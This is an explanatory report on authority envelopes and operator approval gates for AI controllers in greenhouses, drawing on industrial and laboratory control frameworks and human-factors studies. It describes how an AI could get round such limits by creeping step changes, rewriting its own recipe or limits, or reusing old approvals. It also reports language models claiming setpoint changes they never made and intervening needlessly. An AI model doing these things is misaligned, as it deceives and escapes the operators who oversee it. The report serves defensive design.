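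Medicines regulators dealt with this problem long before it came up in greenhouse AI. The European Medicines Agency's *Questions and answers* (2017) on drug manufacturing treats a range for a single setting as proven only while the other settings stay constant. If the safe range for one setting depends on the value of another, the manufacturer can either define the acceptable combinations, which the agency calls a design space, or let one setting vary within a range and keep the others at their targets.

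For the greenhouse, the first choice means adding a joint limit to the permission test:

|VPD of the new pair − VPD of the recipe| ≤ 0.10 kPa

The AI can still use every temperature from 22 to 26 °C, but the humidity it may choose now depends on the temperature. The allowed range is 50–53% at 22 °C, about 52–58% at 24 °C, and about 57–60% at 26 °C. This rules out both bad corners and the Nevada pair. The figure of 0.10 kPa is an example, and a grower would have to choose one for the crop. It should not be much smaller than about 0.05 kPa, because the platform's temperature and humidity sensors, accurate to 0.1 °C and 1.5 percentage points, could together introduce an error of that size.

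The software also has to test the pair as one action. If the AI sends the temperature first and the humidity a minute later, the software may reject the first command even though it would accept the pair, or the room may reach a bad combination in between.

Some joint limits can be built into the separate ranges. *ThermoLLM* (2026), a controller tested on a simulated building, requires each zone's heating setpoint to be below its cooling setpoint, so that heating and cooling do not work against each other. It allows heating setpoints from 12 to 23.25 °C and cooling setpoints from 23.25 to 30 °C. The ranges overlap only at 23.25 °C, so the joint rule only has to exclude the case where both setpoints have that value. Separate temperature and humidity ranges can enforce a VPD limit only if the grower makes them much narrower.

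### Limits that creep

Three rows of the L3 table include the words "from the recipe", but the irrigation row gives only "±20%". If the recipe is 100 litres a day and the software measures the 20% from the latest value, the AI can cut the water to 80 litres, then to 64, 51, 41 and 33, and each cut is within the limit. If the software measures from the recipe, the AI cannot go below 80 litres.

Even if rises and cuts were balanced, the volume would drift downward. A 20% rise followed by a 20% cut turns 100 litres into 96, and ten such pairs leave about 66. Four increases of 2 °C, each measured from the latest value, would take the temperature setpoint from 24 to 32 °C. According to the threat model, tomato pollen fails above 32 °C.

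A step limit has to be measured from the latest value because it is meant to prevent sudden jumps. It therefore cannot replace a range measured from a fixed point, so the envelope needs both.

The AI must also be unable to change the fixed point. If it can write to the recipe, it can change 24 °C to 30 °C and then set the room to 32 °C without breaking the ±2 °C limit. IOGRUCloud's edge controller keeps recipes, setpoints and automation rules in the same configuration database, so an AI that could write to the whole database could change its own limits. Shajari's scheme prevents this by keeping the limits separate from the settings the AI can change. A person or organisation declares a ceiling, protected software works out how much of it the AI may use at the moment, and the AI's own code cannot rewrite the policy or the record of its authority. Shajari has tested the scheme only in simulated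 trading, but the separation itself requires only a second set of file permissions.

Growers still need to change recipes as plants develop. A named person can do that, with each version saved, and the AI can propose a new recipe for approval. A second reason not to let the AI change the growth stage is that, if each stage has its own recipe, moving the crop to the next stage also moves the centre of the temperature, humidity and conductivity limits.

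The baseline for alarms can also drift. The platform's anomaly detector learns what is normal from a rolling 14-day window, so it treats a slow enough change as normal. The threat model recommends also keeping a fixed baseline from when the site was first commissioned.

### Permitted steps that add up to harm

A fixed recipe and a joint limit still leave the order and timing of changes open. Alhazmi (2026), in *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*, tested language models as supervisors of a simulated chemical plant, with a stricter permission test than the greenhouse's:

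allow(action) = static checks AND forward simulation

The static checks covered the list of permitted actions, the range, the step size, the waiting time and the number of actions. The forward simulation ran a copy of the plant six hours ahead, once with the proposed action and once without. It rejected an action that would cause an emergency shutdown, make one happen sooner, or leave too little margin on pressure or temperature.

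Three of the 156 runs ended in an emergency shutdown, although every action the models carried out had passed a simulation test. In one of these runs, the plant's ordinary controllers could have handled the disturbance alone. The model made five changes between hours 4 and 10, liquid levels began to swing, and one vessel drained until the plant shut down at 16.5 hours. The simulation had tested each change separately and only six hours ahead, which was too short for the slow effects to build up.

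Better forecasting wouldn't have solved this, because Alhazmi's simulation already had the plant's exact state and advance knowledge of the disturbance, which no real site has. The test also made little difference to the strongest model, which kept the plant running in all 39 of its runs with or without the checks. The models' main problem was that they intervened unnecessarily, doing so in 40 of the 60 runs that needed no intervention. Alhazmi suggests blocking any move if the plant is forecast to stay within bounds without it, and checking sequences of moves as well as single ones.

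Permitted changes can also add up across rooms. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* points out that each command uses up physical capacity that later commands may need. If ten greenhouse zones share a boiler, each may be allowed to rise by 2 °C, but on a cold night the boiler may not be able to heat all ten at once. The envelope then needs a limit on total heat demand, which the software has to update after every command.

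### A contract for each level

The envelope specifies what the AI may do to the plant. It doesn't specify what the AI should find out first, or how someone would reverse a change. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey of AI agents that help run computer networks and cloud services, put both into an "operational assurance contract" for each autonomy level k:

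contract(k) = (tools, evidence, gates, rollout and rollback, budgets)

L3 covers some of these parts better than others.

| Part | What the contract specifies | What L3 specifies |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | What the AI may read, propose and execute | Four settings to adjust, two to leave alone |
| Evidence | What the AI must collect before it acts | A reason and confidence score in the log, but no minimum |
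| Gates | Checks that no command can go around | The limits on each setting |
| Rollout and rollback | How to introduce, reverse and record a change | A log of old and new values, and undo |
| Budgets | Caps on cost, delay, uncertainty and risk | None |

The gap in the evidence requirements matters most in practice. L3 records a confidence score, but the published rules set no minimum, so the AI could change the temperature with a confidence of 10%. A contract could require readings less than five minutes old from two working sensors, and a confidence score above a stated threshold. The sensor rule is stronger because the confidence score would still be the AI's own estimate.

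Separating reading, proposing and executing also lets an owner compare the list of permissions in the AI's contract with the list of those it actually has. An L2 AI needs tools for reading and proposing, but none for executing. If it holds a working password for the boiler, it has more access than its contract allows.

Bilal and colleagues judge compliance from the record of a whole task. The record has to show that the AI collected the required evidence, stayed within its budgets, passed the gate before every executed action, and followed the rules for rollback and audit. This record must come from the control software, because in at least four of Joo and Kim's 14 runs, the language model reported setpoint changes it had never made.

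Bilal and colleagues propose the contract as a template and do not claim that anyone has shown it to work at every level. Rollback is also easier in their field, where an engineer can often restore a network's previous configuration. A greenhouse operator can restore a setpoint, but that does not undo damage to the crop. A greenhouse contract should therefore state how long each change can last before undoing it no longer helps.

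The two schemes differ most at their highest levels. Bilal and colleagues' highest level lets the AI act continuously, but only inside a narrow envelope with automatic rollback and constant monitoring. The greenhouse's L4 has no such envelope, even though people check the AI least at that level. An owner who wants the benefits of L4 could instead write a fourth envelope that widens the ranges where the site's records support it, keeps the same joint limit on VPD, and still forbids changes to day length.

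## How an operator approval gate works

At L2 the greenhouse AI has no permission to write to the equipment, so every change it proposes has to go through an approval gate. The operator sees a button, but most of the gate is the software around it, which checks each proposal before the operator sees it and again before the equipment receives it.

### One proposal, from request to log

Suppose a zone's recipe is 24 °C and 55% humidity. On a hot afternoon, the AI proposes 25.5 °C and 52%, the mistaken pair from Vakhnovskyi's Nevada case study, because a warmer room needs less cooling. It states that the vapor pressure deficit (VPD) will stay the same.

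The AI sends a proposed change as a structured request that lists the zone, the current and new values, the reason, and the sensor readings that support it. The gate authenticates the sender and numbers the request.

The software then runs every test that doesn't need a person. Both numbers are within the L3 ranges, so the joint limit has to catch the mistake. For that test, the software calculates the VPD from the platform's own equation and ignores the AI's statement about it. The result is 1.56 kPa, which differs from the recipe's 1.34 kPa by more than the allowed 0.10 kPa, so the gate returns the proposal with the reason. The AI resubmits it with 59% humidity, and it passes.

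An operator without a calculator would probably have approved the first version, because both numbers look moderate and saving on cooling is a sensible aim. The mistake also appears in a published paper by the platform's designer, so it is evidently easy to miss.

The operator should then see a description generated from the request itself. If the AI writes a separate description, the screen could show 25.5 °C while the command contains 28 °C. *Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025) describes a framework in which language models plan and carry out work on the control systems of particle accelerators and similar facilities. According to the framework's developer guide, *Human Approval*, a request to write to the equipment lists each control channel and its new value, any safety concerns and the purpose of the step. Vakhnovskyi's sample L2 recommendation gives less detail. It proposes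 lowering the night temperature by 1.5 °C, with a reason, a count of 23 similar growing cycles and a confidence of 76%. It omits two things an operator needs, the present setpoint and what will happen if nobody responds.

At L2 the operator can accept the proposal, dismiss it, schedule it or ask for an explanation. Osprey also lets the operator edit it. An edited proposal is a new proposal, so if the operator changes 59% back to 52%, the software must recalculate the VPD. Vakhnovskyi's platform learns from dismissals, so a hurried operator who dismisses good recommendations may be training the AI to stop making them.

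After someone clicks to approve a change, the gate checks who clicked and whether that person may approve this change in this zone. A greenhouse owner could let any technician on shift approve a 1.5 °C change but require the head grower's approval for a change in day length. The AI's own account should not have permission to approve anything. In a similar example from Anthropic's training material on approval gates, the gate blocks a software release until the release manager has approved a change ticket for that exact version, and the next attempt must include the ticket number.

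The command may then go out a second later, or six hours later if the operator scheduled the change. Immediately before writing the setpoints, the software repeats its checks with fresh readings. Du, Yin and colleagues (2026), who work at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility in Illinois, recommend this second check in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*. They also want each approval to cover a specific target, a specific change and the conditions under which it holds. They propose this design for services across the whole facility but do not report results from running it.

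The software also has to keep anyone else from changing the zone while it works. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework for automated laboratories, has the system lock the equipment and record its state before simulating, testing and executing a change. If a person also has to approve the change, such an early lock could block the zone for an hour while the request waits. It seems better to record the state at the start, lock the zone only at execution, and then compare its current state with the recorded one. Du and colleagues add that a lock should record its owner, expire if the owner fails and allow the operator to revoke it. Without the expiry, a crashed program could prevent anyone from changing the temperature.

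Finally, the software reads the setpoints back from the controller and completes the log. For the log, Du and colleagues list the authenticated caller, the tool and its arguments, the result, the state of the lock and any operator override. A gate's log also needs to record who the approver was, what the approver's screen showed, and the times of the request, decision and execution. If the connection drops before the controller replies, the software should check whether the command ran before retrying, because a missing reply doesn't prove that it failed. A repeated "add five litres of fertiliser" command could do harm, unlike a repeated "25.5 °C" setpoint.

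### What one approval should cover

The second check comes down to five conditions:

execute = same action AND plant state as approved AND approver authorised AND not expired AND not already used

If the approval covers only "a temperature change in zone 3", the operator could accept 25.5 °C and the AI, or an intruder who has taken it over, could send 32 °C under the same approval. The gate can prevent this by storing the approved request where the AI cannot alter it and executing that copy. Similarly, after approval, the sample code in Osprey's guide runs the saved program that the operator saw instead of having the language model write it again.

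The plant can change after the operator approves an action, so the action may no longer be right when it is carried out. Osprey's *Architecture Overview* describes a request to raise the current in a steering magnet by 0.5 A. The software reads 1.2 A, calculates a target of 1.7 A and submits it for the operator's approval. If a colleague raises the current to 2.0 A before the software writes the new value, writing 1.7 A will lower the current by 0.3 A, although the operator approved an increase. The documented sequence would miss this because it rechecks the limits when writing but does not reread the current. A gate can catch the change by refusing to write if the present value differs from the one on the operator's screen. For the greenhouse pair, the approval could also require that the recipe is unchanged and that the zone's sensors still agree.

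Without a named approver, anyone who finds the screen unlocked can accept a proposal, and nobody can later ask them why. Naming the approver also lets the gate withdraw an approval. If a technician loses approval rights at noon, a change they approved for six o'clock should need approval from someone else.

Expiry is easy to forget because most approvals take effect at once. Suppose the operator accepts the warmer room on Monday afternoon while the edge controller is offline. The command waits in a queue and reaches the equipment on Tuesday night, when there is no heat to justify reducing cooling. Osprey can save a paused task and resume it after approval, but neither the paper nor the approval guide specifies an expiry time for pending approvals. An operator could return to a week-old request and approve it with one click.

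The last condition stops the AI from reusing an approval. An AI that keeps a memory of earlier tasks may find that the operator accepted 25.5 °C yesterday and treat this as permission for today. Du and colleagues say that a remembered approval must not authorise a later action. The gate should therefore mark each approval as used, in a record that the AI cannot write to.

### When nobody answers

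The proposal to run the room at 25.5 °C can lapse without harm, because the room stays at 24 °C and the owner pays for a little more cooling. Refusal is the right default for any proposal that would only improve on an acceptable state.

Treating an unanswered approval request as a refusal is the wrong default when inaction causes harm. If an irrigation pump stops while the operator is asleep and the AI asks to start the backup pump, this default leaves the crop without water.

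The software could instead act unless somebody vetoes the proposal in time, which is level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. This would start the pump, but an intruder who can block the operator's messages could then get any proposal through. If an owner uses this rule at all, it should apply only to a short list of actions that somebody has already judged safe and easy to undo.

Handing over to the fallback avoids most of this. After the time limit, a simple timer starts the backup pump on its usual schedule, whatever the AI proposed. Engineers chose and tested that action beforehand, so the AI gains no authority when the operator doesn't respond. However, the fallback uses very little information, so it would water the zone at the standard rate even if the AI had correctly identified a burst pipe flooding it.

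IOGRUCloud's edge controller has a partial fallback, because it can run without the internet on stored recipes, setpoints and learned parameters. But those parameters include the gains the neural network tuned. A fallback for a suspect AI should use fixed gains, in case the learned ones are the problem.

How long the gate can wait depends on how fast the crop suffers. A simple rule for faults is:

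time limit = half the shortest damage time − time to detect the fault − time for the fallback to take effect

Using half the damage time leaves a margin for error. The damage times below come from Vakhnovskyi's threat model. The limits assume ten minutes to detect the fault and twenty minutes for the fallback to take effect.

| What has stopped | Time to damage | Time limit for an answer |
|---|---|---|
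| Irrigation in aeroponics | Minutes | None |
| Climate control in a greenhouse in summer | As little as 1 hour | None |
| Irrigation in thin-film hydroponics (roots in a shallow stream) | 2–4 hours | 30 minutes |
| Irrigation in rockwool (a mineral fibre that holds water) | 6–24 hours | 2.5 hours |
| Irrigation in coco fibre | 12–48 hours | 5.5 hours |

For aeroponics the formula gives a negative number, which means no approval could arrive in time. The fallback has to start the backup pump automatically, almost at once, and tell the operator afterwards. For climate control in summer the formula gives exactly zero, so the fallback has to take over as soon as the software detects the fault. The threat model cites no experiments for these times, and they probably vary with heat and the age of the plants, so a grower should treat them as starting points.

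Engineers often advise that a system should "fail closed". Du and colleagues mean that a request outside the permitted limits should be stopped before it reaches the hardware, while the equipment keeps running. A greenhouse owner could easily misread the term as advice to shut the equipment down. Vakhnovskyi similarly advises against switching off a greenhouse system during a cyberattack, though that is the usual response, because the heat could kill the crop within the hour. Staff should instead cut the outside connections and change to manual or local control.

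Ordinary proposals also need a time limit, because they can go out of date. The 25.5 °C proposal, for example, depends on this afternoon's weather, although a delay wouldn't kill anything. It might be reasonable to allow the operator fifteen minutes to answer and five more minutes for execution.

### More proposals than people can review

All of this assumes that somebody has time to read the proposals. Vakhnovskyi gives 10 to 30 zones as typical for a site with several. Suppose a site has 30, and the AI makes one proposal for each zone every five minutes:

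30 zones × 12 proposals an hour = 360 proposals an hour

360 proposals × 2 minutes = 720 minutes of review an hour = 12 people

Those twelve people would get no breaks. Together they would work 8,640 hours over a 30-day month, 18 times the 480 hours the Illinois site spent on monitoring before its AI took over most of that work.

At 360 proposals an hour, a single operator would have ten seconds for each. If the operator still took two minutes per proposal, 330 would go unanswered every hour, leaving the timeout rule to decide more than nine in ten. The AI would achieve very little if the rule refused unanswered proposals. If the rule approved them, as a veto timer does, the AI would run the site almost unsupervised despite the approval gate.

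The easiest remedy is to make fewer proposals. According to Vakhnovskyi, the platform needs 4 to 8 minutes to recover from a disturbance, and its compressors must run for at least five minutes once started. A new proposal every five minutes would often arrive before the effect of the last one was visible.

The operator can also approve something larger than a single change, or see only some of the changes. These figures are for the same 30 zones over a day. The review times and the 2% are assumptions.

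| What the operator approves | Decisions a day | Review time a day |
|---|---|---|
| Every proposal, at 2 minutes | 8,640 | 288 hours |
| A daily plan for each zone, at 10 minutes | 30 | 5 hours |
| A range for each zone and eight-hour shift, at 3 minutes | 90 | 4.5 hours |
| Only irreversible or unusual proposals, if 2% qualify, at 2 minutes | About 173 | About 6 hours |

One person could review plans, ranges or unusual proposals within a working day if the decisions arrived at convenient times. The operator can review plans and ranges at the start of a day or shift, but unusual proposals arrive at any hour, so the site still needs somebody on call and a timeout rule.

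An operator who approves a range grants a small authority envelope with an expiry time. For example, the operator might allow 24 to 26 °C until six o'clock, with the VPD within 0.10 kPa of the recipe. The system then operates at L3 for that afternoon. Nobody reviews the individual changes, so the limits on steps, totals and combinations must block any change a reviewer would have rejected.

If operators approve only exceptions, the software needs a way to recognise them. Du and colleagues want human confirmation for consequential or irreversible actions on instruments, and for operations that modify data on the host computer. In the greenhouse, changes to day length and growth stage are obvious candidates, since L3 forbids the AI to make them alone. Unusual proposals are harder to define. The software could send the operator any proposal outside the range that operators have approved for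 the same crop and season. That rule has to run outside the AI and, like the cumulative limit in an authority envelope, add up small changes over time.

A plan gives the operator the most information because it shows the changes in order. But the operator is also approving steps that may be hours away, so the conditions attached to each step matter more.

### Approving a whole plan in Osprey

Osprey applies plan approval to real equipment. It writes the complete plan, including what each step needs and produces, before it runs any tool. The operator can approve, edit or reject individual steps. Many AI agents instead choose each action after seeing the result of the last one, so there may be no good moment for a person to step in before something irreversible happens.

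Hellert and colleagues tried it at the Advanced Light Source, an accelerator in California that produces X-rays. The accelerator has insertion devices, which are rows of magnets on either side of the beam with an adjustable gap between them. The request was to find the smallest and largest gap over the previous three days, then move through that range in 30 positions and back, measuring the size of the beam. At each position, the script had to wait five seconds and then take five measurements in about one second, so each device would make roughly 60 movements in six minutes. An operator approving each movement would have had to make a decision every six seconds, whereas approving one script could cover them all.

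But an operator who approves that plan cannot yet see the exact movements, since an early step looks up the range of the gap and a language model writes the script afterwards. Approving only the plan would fail the "same action" condition because the action does not exist yet. Osprey's approval guide includes a pattern for this, in which the operator approves the plan first and the finished code later. The Advanced Light Source shows the plan for review and also requires explicit approval for every step that controls the machine.

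*Safe-SDL* describes Osprey as requiring approval of the plan before any interaction with hardware. The original Osprey paper describes plan approval as optional, with a short typed command that switches it on while the system is running. The strict requirement is specific to the Advanced Light Source's deployment, so another site that installs Osprey has to set its own requirement and should restrict who can change the setting.

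Osprey's current documentation describes three checks before a direct write to the equipment. A kill switch can block all writes, a second check compares the value with the channel's limits and maximum step, and then the operator decides. This order is sensible because the operator doesn't spend time on values that the software would refuse. For each tool, the site can set the approval to "always", "selective" or "skip". Under "selective", Claude, the language model carrying out the task, decides whether to ask for approval. That is too weak for physical equipment, because a model that has misunderstood the task may also misjudge whether the operator needs to review the action.

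*Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2025) reports that the framework cut the preparation time for a representative experiment by a factor of about a hundred, even compared with an expert writing the scripts by hand. *Status of Osprey* (Hellert, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 several US Department of Energy accelerators were using the framework, and work had begun on applying it at the ITER fusion experiment and the Extremely Large Telescope. These results show demand for the framework, but they don't measure how often an operator stopped a bad plan.

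Osprey's approach also suits experiments better than greenhouses because a beam measurement can usually stay paused until the operator returns. In a greenhouse, the sun keeps heating the building while a step in the day's plan awaits approval, so each step needs its own expiry time and a fallback setpoint that applies if the step never runs.

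## How well human approval catches bad decisions

The gate's software can ensure that the equipment receives exactly what the operator approved, but not that the operator approves the right things. Psychologists studied how well people supervise machines long before AI agents existed, and some of their results apply directly to operators who approve an AI's actions.

### Losing track of the process

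Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people do a navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules. Then the system failed. People with poorer situation awareness, or grasp of the situation, took longer to decide what to do without the system. Endsley and Kiris thought people lost situation awareness mainly because they were reading answers instead of working them out. People who kept more control lost less of it.

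An operator who has only clicked "approve" may not know that the heated room takes an hour to warm up, which an operator who had set the temperature by hand all winter would know. The operator needs this knowledge both to judge the AI's proposals and to take over when the AI stops. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces this worry to Bainbridge, who in 1983 called it an irony of automation that the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when needed.

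Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. More automation went with better performance while the automation worked (a correlation of +0.51, on a scale from −1 to +1). It also went with lower situation awareness (−0.29) and with worse performance after the automation broke down and people had to do the job by hand (−0.34).

Both effects on performance were stronger in the six experiments where the automation went from analysing information to choosing or carrying out the action, at +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 for recovery. At L2, the greenhouse AI already chooses the action and the operator only judges it. L2 may therefore reduce the operator's ability to take over, even if the owner thinks of it as the cautious setting.

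The −0.90 figure calls for caution because only nine of the 18 experiments measured recovery, and most of the participants were students. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt this evidence as well as such models, because they think complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, not just in degree. The direction of the effect seems credible as a default assumption for greenhouses, but nobody knows how large the effect is there.

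### Four ways a bad proposal gets through

Suppose the gate has no limit on temperature and humidity in combination, and the operator approves 25.5 °C with 52% humidity, the mistaken pair that dries the air too much. The approval has at least four possible explanations, which require different remedies.

The operator may have seen a sign that the pair was wrong and trusted the AI anyway. This is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. Or the operator may have stopped reading closely because the pair was the fortieth proposal of the day. Mitchell and colleagues call this approval fatigue.

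The other two explanations, too little time and missing information, have little to do with the operator's attitude. With ten seconds per decision, as at the 30-zone site, nobody can work out a vapor pressure deficit (VPD). If the screen shows temperature and humidity but not VPD, even an alert operator with plenty of time may miss the problem.

An operator can approve a bad decision for several reasons at once. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, imagine a power-grid operator who is under time pressure, tired of alerts and short of information, and who accepts unsafe advice because it looks consistent with procedure.

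Some evidence from software distinguishes fatigue from missing information as causes of failed review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with AI agents that work on people's files, and finds that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. These reports show ways that review fails, but they can't be used to estimate how often it fails.

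Fatigue also makes approval records hard to interpret. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. A log of 400 consecutive approvals is therefore poor evidence that all 400 proposals were good.

### Doctors, doses and mammograms

Control rooms would be the best place to measure how well operators catch bad AI decisions, but they use little AI so far. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes AI decision support in the control rooms of electricity transmission operators as "still in its infancy". GridOptions, one of the first such tools in use, offers operators several plans for relieving grid congestion, and the operators decide what to do.

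Intensive care is a closer comparison than most office work, because doctors there set the rate at which a pump delivers a drug. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 doctors worked in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor, a chart and a researcher playing the nurse. For each of six patients, the doctor chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed a recommendation presented as an AI's but written by the researchers. The doctor said whether they would stop the recommended treatment if the patient were about to receive it automatically.

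The doctors stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting cases where they asked for a senior opinion. They also stopped 29% of the 152 safe ones.

Conditions were favourable for catching the unsafe doses, because the doses were extreme and the doctors had no time pressure, with about seven minutes planned for each patient. Eye-tracking data from 19 of the doctors showed that they looked longer at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but did not look back more at the patient's monitor or chart. They may have recognised an absurd dose without investigating it.

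The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

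A wrong category on a mammogram probably looks less alarming than an extreme dose. The doctors in Festor's study had also committed to a dose before they saw the AI's, which may have made them less likely to follow a bad recommendation.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The evidence was weak or absent where experts worked in their own field, and several of the studies that found the bias used paid online workers with no stake in the answer. This is encouraging for growers, but Dratsch's radiologists showed the bias even though they were experts working in their own field.

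For a greenhouse, the mammogram results may be more relevant. A proposal of 35 °C resembles an extreme dose, but the range check rejects it before any operator sees it. The operator instead sees mistakes that look moderate, such as 25.5 °C with 52% humidity. The better the automatic checks are, the harder the remaining errors are to spot, so we shouldn't expect the 83% to carry over.

### People approving software agents

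Two experiments from 2026 measured approval decisions directly, though for office and household tasks. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each about actions an AI agent proposed. Half of the actions broke a restriction the user had set. For example, a user lets the agent send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent fills an ordinarily named file with raw invoices and asks to send it.

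Each group of 20 volunteers saw a different screen.

| What the screen showed | Harmful actions approved | Good actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 s |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the combined consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 s |

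Most of the improvement came from adding facts, which suggests that many bad approvals on the first screen were due to missing information. It is uncertain whether the last step, arranging the same facts better, helped. After statistical adjustment, its plausible effect ranges from 20 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to 4 more. Even on the best screen, the volunteers approved about a quarter of the harmful actions.

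Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked 60% of those seven and took about eight seconds per decision on average.

Some of the other 40% were not ordinary mistakes. Thirty of the 34 people in that group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and some may have welcomed the call.

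These results may not transfer to physical equipment. Greenhouse operators know the crop, can walk over and look at it, and will have to deal with any damage, which should help them catch bad decisions. But they work whole shifts, while Yan's participants finished in about 11 minutes, and a bad setpoint may take hours to show its effects.

### Ten harmful proposals in a thousand

A catch rate means little without knowing how many proposals are harmful. Suppose 10 in 1,000 are, and a reviewer catches 70% of those and wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones:

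harmful proposals let through = 10 × (1 − 0.70) = 3

good proposals blocked = 990 × 0.05 = about 50

The reviewer rejects about 57 proposals, and only 7 of those rejections are correct. At two minutes per proposal, reviewing all 1,000 to catch those 7 takes 33 hours. Applying the experiments' rates to the same 1,000 proposals gives a rough range for these results.

| Rates taken from | Harmful caught | Good rejected | Harmful let through | Good blocked |
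|---|---|---|---|---|
| The illustration | 70% | 5% | 3 | About 50 |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 45% | 8% | 5.5 | About 80 |
| Hossain and colleagues, combined consequence | 76% | 14% | 2.4 | About 140 |
| Yan, approval of every action | 60% | 6% | 4 | About 60 |
| Festor and colleagues | 83% | 29% | 1.7 | About 290 |

The reviewers who caught the most bad proposals also blocked the most good ones. Blocking a good proposal matters little if it would save some cooling, but much more if it would start a backup pump.

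All of these rates come from experiments where at least a third of the proposals were bad. An operator who sees 99 good proposals for every bad one has much less reason to stay alert. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare, so operators in real use probably approve a larger share of bad proposals than they did in these experiments.

### A second reviewer at the same screen

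An owner might ask two people to approve each change. If each missed 30% of harmful proposals and their mistakes were independent, both would miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. On average, 0.9 of the 10 harmful proposals would get through.

But suppose 2 of the 10 look fine on the screen because the temperature sensor is wrong. The first reviewer's 7 catches then all come from the other 8. A second reviewer with the same screen and the same skill also catches seven-eighths of those 8 and neither of the hidden 2:

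harmful proposals let through = 2 + 8 × (1/8) × (1/8) = about 2.1

The second reviewer cuts the number of missed bad proposals from 3 to 2.1, instead of to 0.9. If the sensor hid the problem in all three proposals the first reviewer missed, the second reviewer would catch none of them. If either reviewer can reject a proposal and their wrong rejections are independent, the number of good proposals blocked nearly doubles, to about 97.

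If the second reviewer now has a separate thermometer, and we assume they catch 70% of every kind of error, including the hidden ones, they miss 30% of the 3 errors the first reviewer missed, so 0.9 get through. The whole gain comes from the thermometer, because the second reviewer is no more skilful than before.

### What Article 14 asks for

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the Act, people who oversee such a system must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, and interpret the system's outputs. They must also be able to intervene, and to disregard, override or reverse those outputs. An approve button covers only a small part of that list. In a greenhouse, the operator would also need a display that shows anomalies and a manual control that works if the AI fails.

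The article does not apply yet. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) places critical infrastructure in the 2027 group. An AI that helps run a waterworks is more likely to belong in that group than one that controls the heating for a tomato crop, whose owner may have no duty under the article.

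Telling people about automation bias seems to do little by itself to prevent it. In an experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, people classified images by their mix of dark and light cells. When the AI's advice was wrong, people who had been warned about AI errors misclassified 32% of the images and people who had not been warned misclassified 35%, compared with 4% for people with no AI. The warning made more difference in the second phase, where the error rate was 15% with it and 24% without it, so it may help stop people from adopting the AI's mistakes as their own. An owner who meets the awareness requirement with a training slide should still expect many wrong approvals.

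### Safeguard or scapegoat

One view is that approval is a real safeguard. In the example, the reviewer stops 7 of the 10 harmful proposals that would otherwise reach the equipment. Few other measures can catch a mistake that no rule covers because nobody foresaw it.

The opposing view is that approval mainly decides who takes the blame. Mitchell and colleagues argue that oversight is left almost entirely to users, who lack the means to do it. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) cites research in which people's judgement deteriorated even though they kept formal authority. The approval gate's log can add to the blame placed on operators, because after a crop failure the easiest thing to find in it is the name of the person who approved the action.

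Both descriptions can be accurate, but for different gates. A fair test of a gate is whether a competent person with the same information and time as the operator could have caught the mistake. An operator who reviews 30 daily plans at ten minutes each, with the vapor pressure deficit (VPD) on the screen, has a reasonable chance. A gate that gives the operator ten seconds and no VPD doesn't offer that chance, so it protects the owner more than the plants.

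Software may also do better than people in the cases it can decide. Hossain and colleagues tested an automatic monitor that tracked where each file's contents came from. When used as a gate, it cut the number of harmful effects in 120 runs from 52 to 6 for one AI agent and from 58 to 7 for another, but it also blocked a few good tasks. The researchers suggest sending people the cases where the monitor lacks the evidence to decide. That seems a better use of an operator's attention than checking numbers that a program can check.

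### Changes that might help

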